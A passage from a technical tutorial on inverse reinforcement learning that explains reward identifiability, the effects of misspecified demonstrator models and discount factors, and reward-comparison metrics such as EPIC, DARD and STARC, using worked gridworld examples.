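log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = β(Q⋆(s, a) − Q⋆(s, b))

With β known, the expert's action probabilities therefore determine the exact difference in value between any two actions in the same state. They don't determine whether shaping has added the same amount to the value of every action in a state, or how an action's expected reward is divided among its outcomes. Skalse and Abate prove that these are the only ambiguities, and that the same is true for a maximum causal entropy expert whose α is known.

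The coin grid shows where the extra information comes from. Suppose the expert in layout A has strayed to (2, 1) after three steps, with the coin still at (2, 0). It can step down onto the coin and then leave, earning 3 + w, or continue along row 1, earning 3. With β = 1, the odds that a Boltzmann expert steps down rather than right are eʷ to 1, or about 55 to 1 if the coin is worth 4 and 2.7 to 1 if it is worth 1. An optimal expert would never have strayed to (2, 1), and if it started there it would step down every time in both cases, so its choice would reveal only that the coin is worth having.

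Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about people who compare pairs of trajectories. If people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, their error rate shows how far apart the options are, whereas comparisons without mistakes show only which option is better. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. In the grid, distinguishing a weight of 4 from a weight of 6 means distinguishing odds of 55 to 1 from odds of 403 to 1 in a state that the expert rarely visits.

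An optimal expert identifies the reward only up to what Skalse and Abate call an optimality-preserving transformation. R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if there is a function ψ such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. This resembles the formula of Metelli and colleagues, with ψ in place of V. The non-optimal actions can fall short by any amount, so their order is unknown. Unless the environment has just one state and two actions, there are always rewards that share their optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

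| What one observes, without limit | What it settles in the original environment |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann or maximum entropy policy | The ordering of all policies |
| Optimal policy in every state, including all ties | Which policies are optimal |
| Optimal policy that doesn't show all ties | Less than that |
| Trajectories of an optimal expert | Which actions are optimal in the states it visits |

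The difference between the second and fourth rows matters in practice because demonstrations are trajectories. If someone could ask the expert in layout A what it would do off its usual path, the answers would narrow the range for w from everything above −2 to between 0 and 6. The answer at (2, 1) would show that w is at least 0. At (3, 1), with two steps left and the coin still on the grid, the expert would head for the exit instead of the coin, so w is at most 6. The narrower range still includes weights below 2, which fail in layout B.

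### Harmless here, harmful elsewhere

If a Boltzmann or maximum entropy model is correct and the data are unlimited, the remaining ambiguity about the reward does not make the learned policy worse in the original environment. All the feasible rewards rank policies the same way, so a policy that is optimal for one of them is optimal for the true reward. If the expert is instead optimal and its full policy is visible, the same policies are still optimal for all the feasible rewards.

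The guarantee fails when the dynamics change. Suppose an action leads to state x or state y with equal probability, and both outcomes are truly worth 0. A reward of 1,000 for x and −1,000 for y has the same average, so S′-redistribution allows it and no demonstration can rule it out. If the probability of x rises to 0.51 in the new environment, this reward makes the action seem worth 20. Replacing the 1,000 with a million makes it 20,000, so the error can be large even when the two environments are nearly identical. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any expected rewards one chooses, some feasible reward gives them to the actions wherever the dynamics differ.

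In the coin grid nothing happens by chance, so redistribution affects only impossible moves. But if someone polishes the floor so that the agent can slide from (1, 0) to (3, 0) in one move, the old demonstrations contain no evidence about what that move is worth.

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action rules out redistribution but still allows shaping. The shaped reward then includes the term γE[Φ(s′)], averaged under the old dynamics. Under the new dynamics the average is different, so the shaping terms no longer cancel. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, the error can be too.

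Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. Shaping for γ = 0.9 adds 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A learner that uses γ = 0.95 then receives correct shaping plus an extra reward of −0.05Φ(s′) for arriving in s′, and the demonstrations place no limit on Φ. Skalse and Abate show that the optimal policies can then differ, unless actions do not affect where the agent goes.

These are worst cases, and an IRL program need not return such an extreme reward. Which reward it returns depends on the program's built-in criteria, such as a penalty on large weights, and not on the expert. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, reduce the ambiguity.

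### Estimating the set from limited data

According to *Offline Inverse RL*, a 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues recast IRL as the problem of computing the whole feasible set. In a 2023 paper, they studied how much data this takes. The learner can query any state, action and time step, and each query returns a sampled next state and a sampled expert action. They measure the error in the estimated set as the largest distance from any reward in either the estimated or the true set to the nearest reward in the other. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference at any state, action and time step.

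For S states, A actions and H steps, they prove that the number of queries needed to get within ε with probability 1 − δ is at least of order

(H³SA / ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. Halving the allowed error takes four times as many queries, and doubling the length of the task takes eight times as many.

A small error in the transition probabilities shifts the estimated set of rewards only slightly, but a single mistake about the expert's policy can greatly increase the error bound. The estimate depends on which actions the expert ever takes, not how often, because an optimal expert takes only optimal actions. In a six-step task, misjudging one action at the first step, for example by reading a slip as a deliberate choice, raises the error bound to 12/7, or about 1.7, while the largest possible difference between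 rewards from −1 to 1 is 2.

Extra assumptions about the reward can make the estimate less stable. Metelli and colleagues give an example where the reward depends only on the state and the expert's action leads to one of two states. The true probability of the first state is slightly above one half, but the estimate is slightly below. If the true reward is 1 for the first state and −1 for the second, no reward in the estimated set is within distance 1 of it, however small the error in the probability. They find similar instability when the reward must be the same at every time step, or when the expert's action must be better than the others by a fixed margin. All three assumptions are common in IRL.

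Noisy experts are easier to learn from in that the error in the learned reward shrinks quickly as demonstrations are added. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study maximum entropy IRL with a reward that is linear in known features, and find that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. Their error measure ignores combinations of weights that the expert's behaviour can't identify, so a small error doesn't mean that the demonstrations have identified the whole reward.

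### Picking one reward from the set

Some uses need a single reward, and normalisation is the practice of adding a rule that selects one. For a maximum entropy expert, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, write every compatible reward in the form

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + f(s) − γE[f(s′)]

where f is any function of the state (with mild conditions if there are infinitely many states). The simplest choice is f = 0, which makes the reward α times the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities. The commuter who takes the bridge on 80% of mornings then has a reward of log 0.8 = −0.22 for the bridge and log 0.2 = −1.61 for the tunnel. This reproduces the commuter's behaviour perfectly, but it is only behaviour cloning written as a reward.

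*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* uses a more meaningful rule. The analyst fixes the average reward in each state, Σ_b μ(b | s) r(s, b) = g(s), by choosing the action weights μ and the target g. With α = 1, the method has three steps:

1. Estimate the expert's policy π from the demonstrations.
2. Solve Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γE[Q(s′, a′)], where a′ is drawn from μ.
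3. Set r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b μ(b | s) Q(s, b) + g(s).

The solution is unique. Putting all of μ on the tunnel and setting g = 0 gives rewards of 0 for the tunnel and 1.39 for the bridge. Spreading μ evenly gives −0.69 and 0.69. Economists have long used rules of this kind, usually setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. In the paper's experiments, the method stayed stable when the reference action was rare, whereas an earlier method that relied on frequent observations of that action got worse.

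Normalisation selects a single reward, but whether that reward is correct depends on the normalisation rule. For a noisy expert on the coin grid, setting the reward for waiting to −1 in every state recovers the true reward, because waiting does have a reward of −1 everywhere. Setting it to 0 fits the demonstrations equally well, but it gives ordinary steps a reward of 0 and the last step onto the exit a reward of 8 after four steps and 6 after six.

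The same paper proves that the rule makes no difference when comparing policies under the original dynamics and discount factor. It does matter under new ones, or when someone interprets the learned reward as a description of what the expert values. Belomestny and colleagues select their reward by a least-squares criterion, which they describe as choosing a representative of the feasible set, not as removing the ambiguity.

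### Experts who discount differently

Even the guarantee for the original environment depends on how the expert discounts the future. The results so far assume exponential discounting, where a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Behavioural studies suggest that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with weight 1/(1 + kt), so their preferences can reverse as time passes.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. The paper distinguishes three kinds of agent. A resolute agent sticks to the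 plan and exercises, a naive one buys the membership and then goes home, and a sophisticated one foresees that it would go home and so never buys the membership.

For noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated agents, the demonstrations identify the reward up to an adjusted form of potential shaping. The adjustment uses the expert's discounting, which is a problem if the learner discounts exponentially. Suppose we lower the reward for both choices at the gym by 30, so that exercising is worth −46 and going home from there −30. We also raise the reward for buying by 15, to 14. With k = 1, the expert gives half weight to a reward one step away, so the two changes cancel at the start, and at the gym both options drop equally. Naive and sophisticated agents therefore behave exactly as before.

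A learner with γ = 0.9 would act differently under the two rewards. Under the original reward, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so the learner joins the gym. Under the altered reward, the same plan is worth 14 − 41.4 + 24.3 = −3.1, so it goes straight home.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with any true reward in almost any environment whose episodes have a fixed maximum length, unless γ equals the weight the expert gives to a reward one step away. The learner can then end up with the wrong policy even if the environment hasn't changed, the demonstrations are unlimited and the model of the expert is correct.

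## Checking the model of the demonstrator

Suppose the demonstrator in layout B of the coin grid doesn't know that it can pick up the coin. It walks straight to the exit and earns 2, although the designer who will use the learned reward values the coin at 4. An IRL program that models the demonstrator as well informed and optimal infers that the detour, which earns w, is worth no more than the straight path, so w is at most 2. A policy trained on a weight below 2 also walks past the coin.

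The regret is 2, but comparing the policy with the demonstrator does not reveal the problem, because both earn 2 and the return ratio is 1. More demonstrations don't help either, and under the Boltzmann model they make things worse. The demonstrator never moves up from (2, 0) to (2, 1), where the coin is, so the lower w is, the better it fits the data. Maximum likelihood estimation therefore sets w to the lowest value allowed, as if the demonstrator strongly disliked coins.

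If the model of this demonstrator were correct, the straight path would fit every value of w, so the program could learn nothing about coins from it.

### When a wrong model matters

Some errors in the behavioural model are harmless, so it helps to have a test. In their 2024 paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. Let g be the demonstrator's real rule and f the rule that the program assumes. The demonstrator has the true reward R⋆ and follows the policy g(R⋆). With unlimited data, the program finds a reward R_h that would produce the same policy under its own rule:

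f(R_h) = g(R⋆)

The model f is *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
4. f and g give different policies for at least one reward.

The first condition is the most important, since it limits the error in the learned reward. The second requires the program to stay within the same limit when its model is right, which excludes cases where two mistakes cancel. The third ensures that the program is never given behaviour that is impossible under its model, and the fourth that the model is misspecified. Skalse and Abate mostly measure the error in the reward with the STARC distance, which is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in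 opposite orders. A reward that gives all policies the same value is at distance 0.5 from every reward that doesn't.

For the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, they prove that f is ε-robust to g if and only if g(R) = f(t(R)), where t changes the reward by at most ε. This means the real demonstrator, g, must act exactly as the assumed one, f, would with a slightly different reward. The demonstrator who doesn't know about the coin acts like a well-informed one whose coin weight is 0, so the program's error is the coin's entire value.

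### A wrong temperature

The same result shows why a wrong β does no harm. Multiplying a reward by 2 doubles every Q⋆ value, so a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 acts like one with β = 2 and half the reward. A program that assumes the wrong β therefore returns a scaled copy of the true reward, which ranks all policies correctly. A wrong weight α in the maximum causal entropy model also only rescales the reward.

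*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that this is the only kind of error either model tolerates if the learned reward has to rank all policies correctly. If the reward only has to have the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates much more. It works for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, such as one who acts optimally nine times out of ten and at random otherwise. The optimality model tolerates no errors by either standard.

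The demonstrator who walks past the coin is not in the tolerated class, because the action it takes most often isn't the best one. The maximum entropy driver with three equally good routes is also outside the class, because it starts on the shared leg two thirds of the time even though both first moves are equally good.

Engineers often fix part of the reward, which prevents the program from compensating for a wrong temperature by scaling the whole reward. In layout A, a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 who has strayed to (2, 1) steps down onto the coin with odds of 55 to 1. A program that assumes β = 3 and uses only this choice infers a coin weight of 4/3 instead of 4. If it can also shrink the step penalty and the exit reward to a third, the resulting policy still fetches the coin in layout B. If the step penalty is fixed at 1, the detour adds 2 in step penalties and the policy skips the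 coin.

### Small changes in behaviour

A program has to estimate the demonstrator's policy from samples. Ideally, a small error in that estimate would cause only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a behavioural model has this property exactly when rewards more than ε apart always lead to policies more than δ apart. They also prove that no continuous model, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, meets this condition for any ε below 1 and any positive δ.

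The proof relies on demonstrators who are nearly indifferent between outcomes. Multiplying any reward and its negative by a tiny number gives two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders but both produce almost random behaviour. With β = 1 and two actions, a demonstrator who values the first action 0.01 more than the second picks it 50.25% of the time, and one who values it 0.01 less picks it 49.75% of the time. Excluding small rewards does not solve this, because adding the same large shaping term to both rewards makes them arbitrarily large without changing the behaviour.

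The theorem is less worrying when the demonstrator has clear preferences. For the commuter who takes the bridge on 80% of mornings, the program would get the preference backwards only if the estimate were off by more than 30 percentage points.

### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

In 2023, Skalse and Abate showed that any error in the discount factor or the dynamics can leave the learned reward with the wrong optimal policies. They presumed that small errors would still lead to similar policies, but a year later they proved that this is false in the worst case.

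The theorem on discounting covers every behavioural model whose policies stay the same under potential shaping, including all three standard models. If the program's discount factor differs even slightly from the demonstrator's, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The only exceptions are environments where actions have no effect on the next state.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how this happens. An agent can go from s₀ straight to s₂, or visit s₁ on the way. Applied to any reward function, potential shaping with Φ(s₁) = x adds γx to the reward for the step from s₀ to s₁ and subtracts x from the reward for the step from s₁ to s₂. An agent with discount factor γ discounts the subtraction to −γx at s₀, so the two changes cancel. For an agent with discount factor γ′, they add (γ − γ′)x to the return from going through s₁, and this amount can be arbitrarily large.

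Here are some numbers, with γ = 0.9 and x = −100:

| | s₀ to s₂ directly | s₀ to s₁ | s₁ to s₂ | Value via s₁, γ = 0.9 | Value via s₁, γ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.78 |
| Shaped reward | 1 | −90 | 102 | 1.8 | 0.78 |

A demonstrator with γ = 0.9 behaves identically under both rewards. With γ = 0.89, the best route still goes through s₁ under the original reward, but the direct route is best under the shaped reward. The shaped reward isn't especially strange, because it describes an investment. The agent gives up 90 now to get 102 later, and small changes in the discount factor often determine whether an investment is worth making.

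The figure of 0.5 comes from a short argument. If the designer judges policies by a discount factor that differs from the demonstrator's, there is a reward R† such that the demonstrator acts the same under R† and −R†, while the designer ranks policies in opposite orders under the two. The program receives the same data in both cases, so it returns the same answer. Since R† and −R† are at distance 1, that answer is at least 0.5 from one of them. If the designer instead uses the demonstrator's discount factor, the program's own model cannot distinguish such a pair of rewards either, and the second condition fails.

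The theorem on dynamics is similar, with S′-redistribution in place of shaping. The appendix describes a grid with edges that wrap round and a slippery floor. An agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these three moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Each reward gives the negative of its values for the matching moves to the left, and 0 for moves straight up or down. On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns 1 on average under either reward, so the demonstrator behaves the same. On a dry floor, the first reward sends an agent right and the second sends it left. The theorem applies even if the two floors differ only slightly in the outcome of one action in one state.

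These errors may not show up in the setting where the program learned the reward. When a Boltzmann model fits the demonstrator's policy exactly, the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state is the best action under the learned reward, given the discount factor and dynamics used to learn it. Training with the same discount factor and dynamics therefore gives a policy that copies the demonstrator's most frequent actions, however wrong those assumptions are. The error appears when somebody trains with a different discount factor or in different dynamics, or reads the learned reward as a description of what the demonstrator wants.

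Skalse and Abate point out in both papers that limiting the set of possible rewards can remove the counterexamples, but they warn that the true reward has to be in the smaller set. In the coin grid, if only w is unknown, the learned reward can't include shaping. A demonstrator with γ = 0.9 fetches the coin in layout B if w is above 2.57, compared with 2 for one who doesn't discount. If the discounting demonstrator walks past a coin worth 2.3, a program written for an undiscounted demonstrator will give 2 as the upper limit on w. An undiscounted policy trained on that reward may then lose 0.3, and the loss from this mistake can never exceed 0.57.

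### A more hopeful bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked much the same question and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ, such as the coin's weight, and measure the error as the squared distance between the inferred and the true parameters. To measure how wrong the behavioural model is, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrator's action probabilities p and the model's q:

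KL = Σ p log(p / q)

It is zero if the two agree, and large if the demonstrator often does things that the model considers unlikely.

The first theorem in "On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models" shows that a small error in the model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a demonstrator whose divergence from the model is arbitrarily small in every state, and for whom the demonstrated actions are the most likely. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

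In an example from Hong and colleagues, the demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers earn more if θ is near 0, and high numbers if θ is near 1. The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model with one exception: if θ is below 0.001, it greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the overall probabilities barely change. But if the only demonstration is the number 1, the inferred θ is near 1 when the true θ is near 0. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the demonstrator would have to depart from the model on exactly the actions in the dataset.

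Their second theorem adds two assumptions. One is that the true parameters are the only ones that fit the demonstrator's behaviour best. The other is *strong log-concavity*, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. If θ̃ are the inferred parameters and D is the average KL divergence over the states that the demonstrator visits, then on average over datasets

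‖θ̃ − θ⋆‖² ≤ 2D / c

With unlimited data, the reasoning takes three steps:

1. At the true parameters, the model's average log-likelihood falls short of a perfect fit by D.
2. The inferred parameters cannot fit better than perfectly, so they beat the true ones by at most D.
3. Because of the curvature, moving a distance r away from the best-fitting parameters lowers the fit by at least cr²/2. So cr²/2 is at most D.

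The bound gets looser as c gets smaller. In a Boltzmann model of the commuter with β = 1, θ is the bridge's reward minus the tunnel's. If θ can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105, and a divergence of 0.01 limits the error in θ to 0.44. If the range is −5 to 5, c drops to 0.0066 and the limit rises to 1.7, because a commuter with θ near either end of that range would almost always make the same choice.

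Strong log-concavity, taken literally, fails in many tasks because it must hold in every state. In the coin grid, for example, w no longer affects any choice once the agent has picked up the coin, so the curvature there is zero. The three steps above need curvature only on average over the visited states, which is more realistic. Hong and colleagues give a worse counterexample on a 3 × 3 grid, where going up is optimal for θ between 0 and 4 and between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. A demonstrator who goes up could have θ in either of the two outer ranges.

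They also bound D for particular mistakes. If the demonstrator's discount factor is γ⋆ and the program assumes γ̃, D is at most

2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ⋆| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ⋆))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. A similar bound holds for wrong beliefs about the dynamics. Both shrink to zero as the mistake does, but they are very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula allows a divergence of 500.

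The experiments were more informative. In three 8 × 4 gridworlds, the agent could head for a goal worth 3 or a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. About 30% of the time, it moved in a different direction from the one it chose. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk and headed for the goal despite the danger. Others were short-sighted and preferred the waypoint. The program had to infer the goal's value from their behavior while assuming neither bias. In all three worlds, small divergences between the assumed and actual demonstrators led to small errors in the inferred value, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

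The second task was Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Simulated pilots who misjudged the thrusters, or who hadn't finished learning, produced the same pattern. Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. The people tended not to account for gravity, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the program's model of the pilot from near-optimal towards this imitation policy, the error in the inferred position fell steadily.

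These 2022 results are encouraging, but each task had only one unknown number. The human test also moved the model straight towards the policy that stood in for the people, whereas a researcher improving a model doesn't know which direction to move it.

### Why the two analyses disagree

The two sets of theorems are compatible. Skalse and Abate ask whether the program goes badly wrong for at least one reward, while Hong and colleagues' bound applies to a single true reward and averages over datasets.

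The assumption of a unique best fit matters even more. If the parameters can express potential shaping, changing θ in some directions has no effect on behaviour, so the likelihood is flat in those directions, c is zero and the bound is infinite. Skalse and Abate, whose counterexamples lie in exactly these directions, object that most real problems violate the uniqueness assumption. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong, and say they made it to keep identifiability separate from the effect of a wrong model.

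The measures of distance also differ. The distance between parameters can be large for rewards that lead to the same behaviour, and small for rewards that lead to different behaviour, such as coin weights just above and just below 2 in layout B. Hong and colleagues chose the distance between parameters because the test environment is unknown, and an unfavourable one can magnify any disagreement between two rewards.

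The hopeful result is therefore more relevant to a reward with a few weights on well-chosen features, if the demonstrations clearly determine those weights. The pessimistic theorems are more relevant to a neural network that assigns a reward to every transition, because such a network can represent almost any shaping term. In their longer 2024 study, Skalse and Abate expect that nobody will fully eliminate misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

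### Options the demonstrator never considered

The demonstrator who didn't know about the coin was choosing from fewer options than the program assumed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this kind of error, using the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheap ones. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

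The program treats the demonstration c as a noisy choice from a set C:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), summed over all c′ in C

where r(c) is the return of c under θ. The numerator doesn't depend on C, so a wrong set affects the inference only through the sum, which covers the alternatives that the person supposedly turned down.

Freedman and colleagues simulated this in four 20 × 20 gridworlds with lava, using 24 cases for each kind of error. They measured regret against the policy that the program would have learned from the correct set, so regret is negative when an error happens to produce a better policy.

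| Could the person choose the best option? | Program's set, compared with the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves options out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the program usually learned an equally good policy. The average in the last row is high because of a few cases with very large regret, up to 24.7. These happen when the person picks the least bad of several bad paths and the program's set otherwise contains only better ones. In one case, the person's path was the longest in the program's set and crossed the most lava, so the learned reward favored long paths through lava.

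The regrets in the first two rows are equal and opposite. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would choose the same option from either set, swapping the two sets turns a regret of r into −r. The average regret is therefore zero when both orders are equally likely, but the mistake can still be harmful in a particular case.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, because leaving out any that the person had can lead to the worst case. This would not have helped in the coin grid, where the program went wrong by including a detour that the demonstrator never considered. They also suggest watching for choices that should be impossible under the assumed set. Such a choice shows that the set is wrong, and the robot should then fall back on a safe policy.

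### Learning the biases along with the reward

Behaviour alone cannot determine both how the demonstrator plans and what they want, which limits the obvious remedy of having the program learn both. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner, and look for pairs (p, R) of a planner and a reward with p(R) = π, where π is the observed policy.

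Any reward can be paired with a planner p that produces the person's policy π, since p can ignore the reward and always output π. Watching the person in more environments doesn't rule out any rewards, because such a planner can produce the behaviour observed there too.

One might expect simplicity to rule out such contrived explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair, and find several pairs that are about as simple as any that fit:

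- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

The most troubling alternative is the true planner and reward with both reversed. If a person plans in a certain way to get R, a planner that flips the sign of its reward and then plans in the same way behaves identically when given −R. Describing the reversal takes only a few extra symbols, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what somebody wants from its exact opposite.

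They also argue that the true pair is more complex than the contrived ones because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full description would have to include the sizes of these effects. They support this conjecture with examples, not a proof. The argument about reversed pairs doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it holds only for a programming language in which reversing a pair is easy to describe.

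Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the program needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which observation alone can't supply. Even a modest assumption, that people don't systematically aim for the worst outcome, rules out the reversed pair. Hong and colleagues describe several attempts along these lines. In 2018, Reddy and colleagues learned a person's mistaken beliefs about the dynamics together with the reward, which made the learned reward more accurate. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases in general from demonstrations on similar tasks, but found this difficult without prior knowledge. In 2021, Chan and colleagues found that a demonstrator with a known bias can reveal more about the reward than an optimal one.

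### Checks to run

The easiest check is to ask the demonstrators what they knew and which options they considered. In the coin grid, one question about the coin would be more informative than a thousand further demonstrations. The answers can be wrong, and trusting them is a normative assumption, but usually a much weaker one than assuming that the demonstrator is optimal.

The next step is to list the demonstrated actions that the fitted model makes least probable. A few such actions will occur by chance. If they cluster in one place, such as around coins, the demonstrator may have a belief about that place that isn't built into the program. A good fit is only weak evidence that the model of the demonstrator is right, as the example of the drivers with three equal routes showed.

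To find out whether the discount factor matters:

1. Choose a range that plausibly contains the demonstrator's discount factor, such as 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99.
2. Infer a reward under each.
3. Train a policy on each reward, using the same discount factor for all of them.
4. Compare the policies' actions in the layouts where the reward will be used.

The third step is easy to get wrong. If each policy is trained with the discount factor used to infer its reward, and the rewards are flexible enough to fit the demonstrations exactly, all the policies will copy the demonstrator's favourite actions and agree perfectly, so comparing them would reveal nothing.

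Suppose an optimal demonstrator in layout B fetches the coin. Then w is at least 2 if the program assumes no discounting, and at least 2.57 if it assumes γ = 0.9. This difference has no practical effect, because an undiscounted policy fetches the coin for any weight above 2. If the demonstrator walks past the coin, w is at most 2 with no discounting and at most 2.57 with γ = 0.9, and the policy may depend on which discount factor the program assumed.

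The same procedure works for the probability of slipping and for the choice between the Boltzmann and maximum entropy models. Varying the temperature is less necessary unless part of the reward is fixed. Refitting after dropping or resampling some of the demonstrations is also useful, since a policy that changes when three trajectories are removed is based on very little evidence.

Agreement between the refits rules out only the errors the engineer tested for. The test on discounting would miss a demonstrator who doesn't know about the coin, because a Boltzmann program infers a very low weight for the coin whatever discount factor it assumes. A simulation can catch this kind of mistake. The engineer picks a plausible reward, simulates demonstrators with various biases, runs the whole IRL program on their behaviour and measures the regret of the resulting policy under the chosen reward. With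 a coin worth 4 and a demonstrator who ignores it, the regret in layout B is 2. The engineer can use that figure to decide how much effort to put into finding out whether the real demonstrators knew about the coin.

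## Measuring how far a learned reward is from the true one

An engineer who simulates demonstrators knows the true reward, and can compare the learned reward with it directly instead of training a policy and scoring that. This avoids blaming the reward for training failures, and it can expose errors that a policy's score hides. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on this reward goes to A and gets a perfect score. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the user's last choice, instead of B.

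### Why Euclidean distance fails

The Euclidean distance between two rewards, the square root of their summed squared differences, doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. For a tiny number ε, the rewards εR and −εR are almost no distance apart, yet they rank policies in opposite orders unless all policies have equal value under R. Scaling a reward up or adding potential shaping can make the distance arbitrarily large without changing the ranking.

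In layout B of the coin grid, coin weights of 2.1 and 1.9 differ by only 0.2 but lead to different policies, because the threshold for fetching the coin lies between them. Weights of 4 and 2.1 differ by 1.9 but lead to the same policy. A better measure can ignore scale and shaping, but any distance that changes smoothly with the weight will be nearly the same just above and just below the threshold.

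### EPIC, DARD and STARC

Three measures follow the same plan, which is to remove shaping, remove scale and then take a distance. Gleave and colleagues proposed the oldest, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It works like this:

1. Choose a distribution over states, one over actions, and a coverage distribution, which sets the transitions on which to compare the rewards.
2. Replace each reward R with a canonical version

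   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

   where S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action.
3. Draw transitions from the coverage distribution and compute the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards.
4. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

Shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s). It lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting that average in step 2 cancels the change. The term for s′ cancels the other part of the shaping, and the last term removes any constant. Step 3 handles normalisation because correlation does not depend on scale.

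Because S and S′ are independent, step 2 evaluates the reward on transitions that can't happen, such as a robot teleporting across a room. A neural network that never trained on such transitions gives them arbitrary values. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws the states from a model of the dynamics:

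C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The other steps are the same. The last term still pairs states that may not follow each other, but they are at least close together.

Neither method removes S′-redistribution, which changes how an action's average reward is spread over its outcomes. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, defined a family of distances that do, called Standardised Reward Comparison. Their simplest version fixes any policy π, such as one that acts at random, and works out its expected return V(s) from each state under the reward in question. Then:

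1. Replace R(s, a, s′) with E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s), which is how much better action a is than following π from the start.
2. Divide the result by its length, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Take the distance between the two standardised rewards.

Skalse and Abate use a variant whose first step picks the shortest reward that differs from R only by shaping and redistribution. They also halve the final distance. If θ is the angle between the standardised rewards u and v, both of length 1, the law of cosines gives

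‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ = 4 sin²(θ/2)

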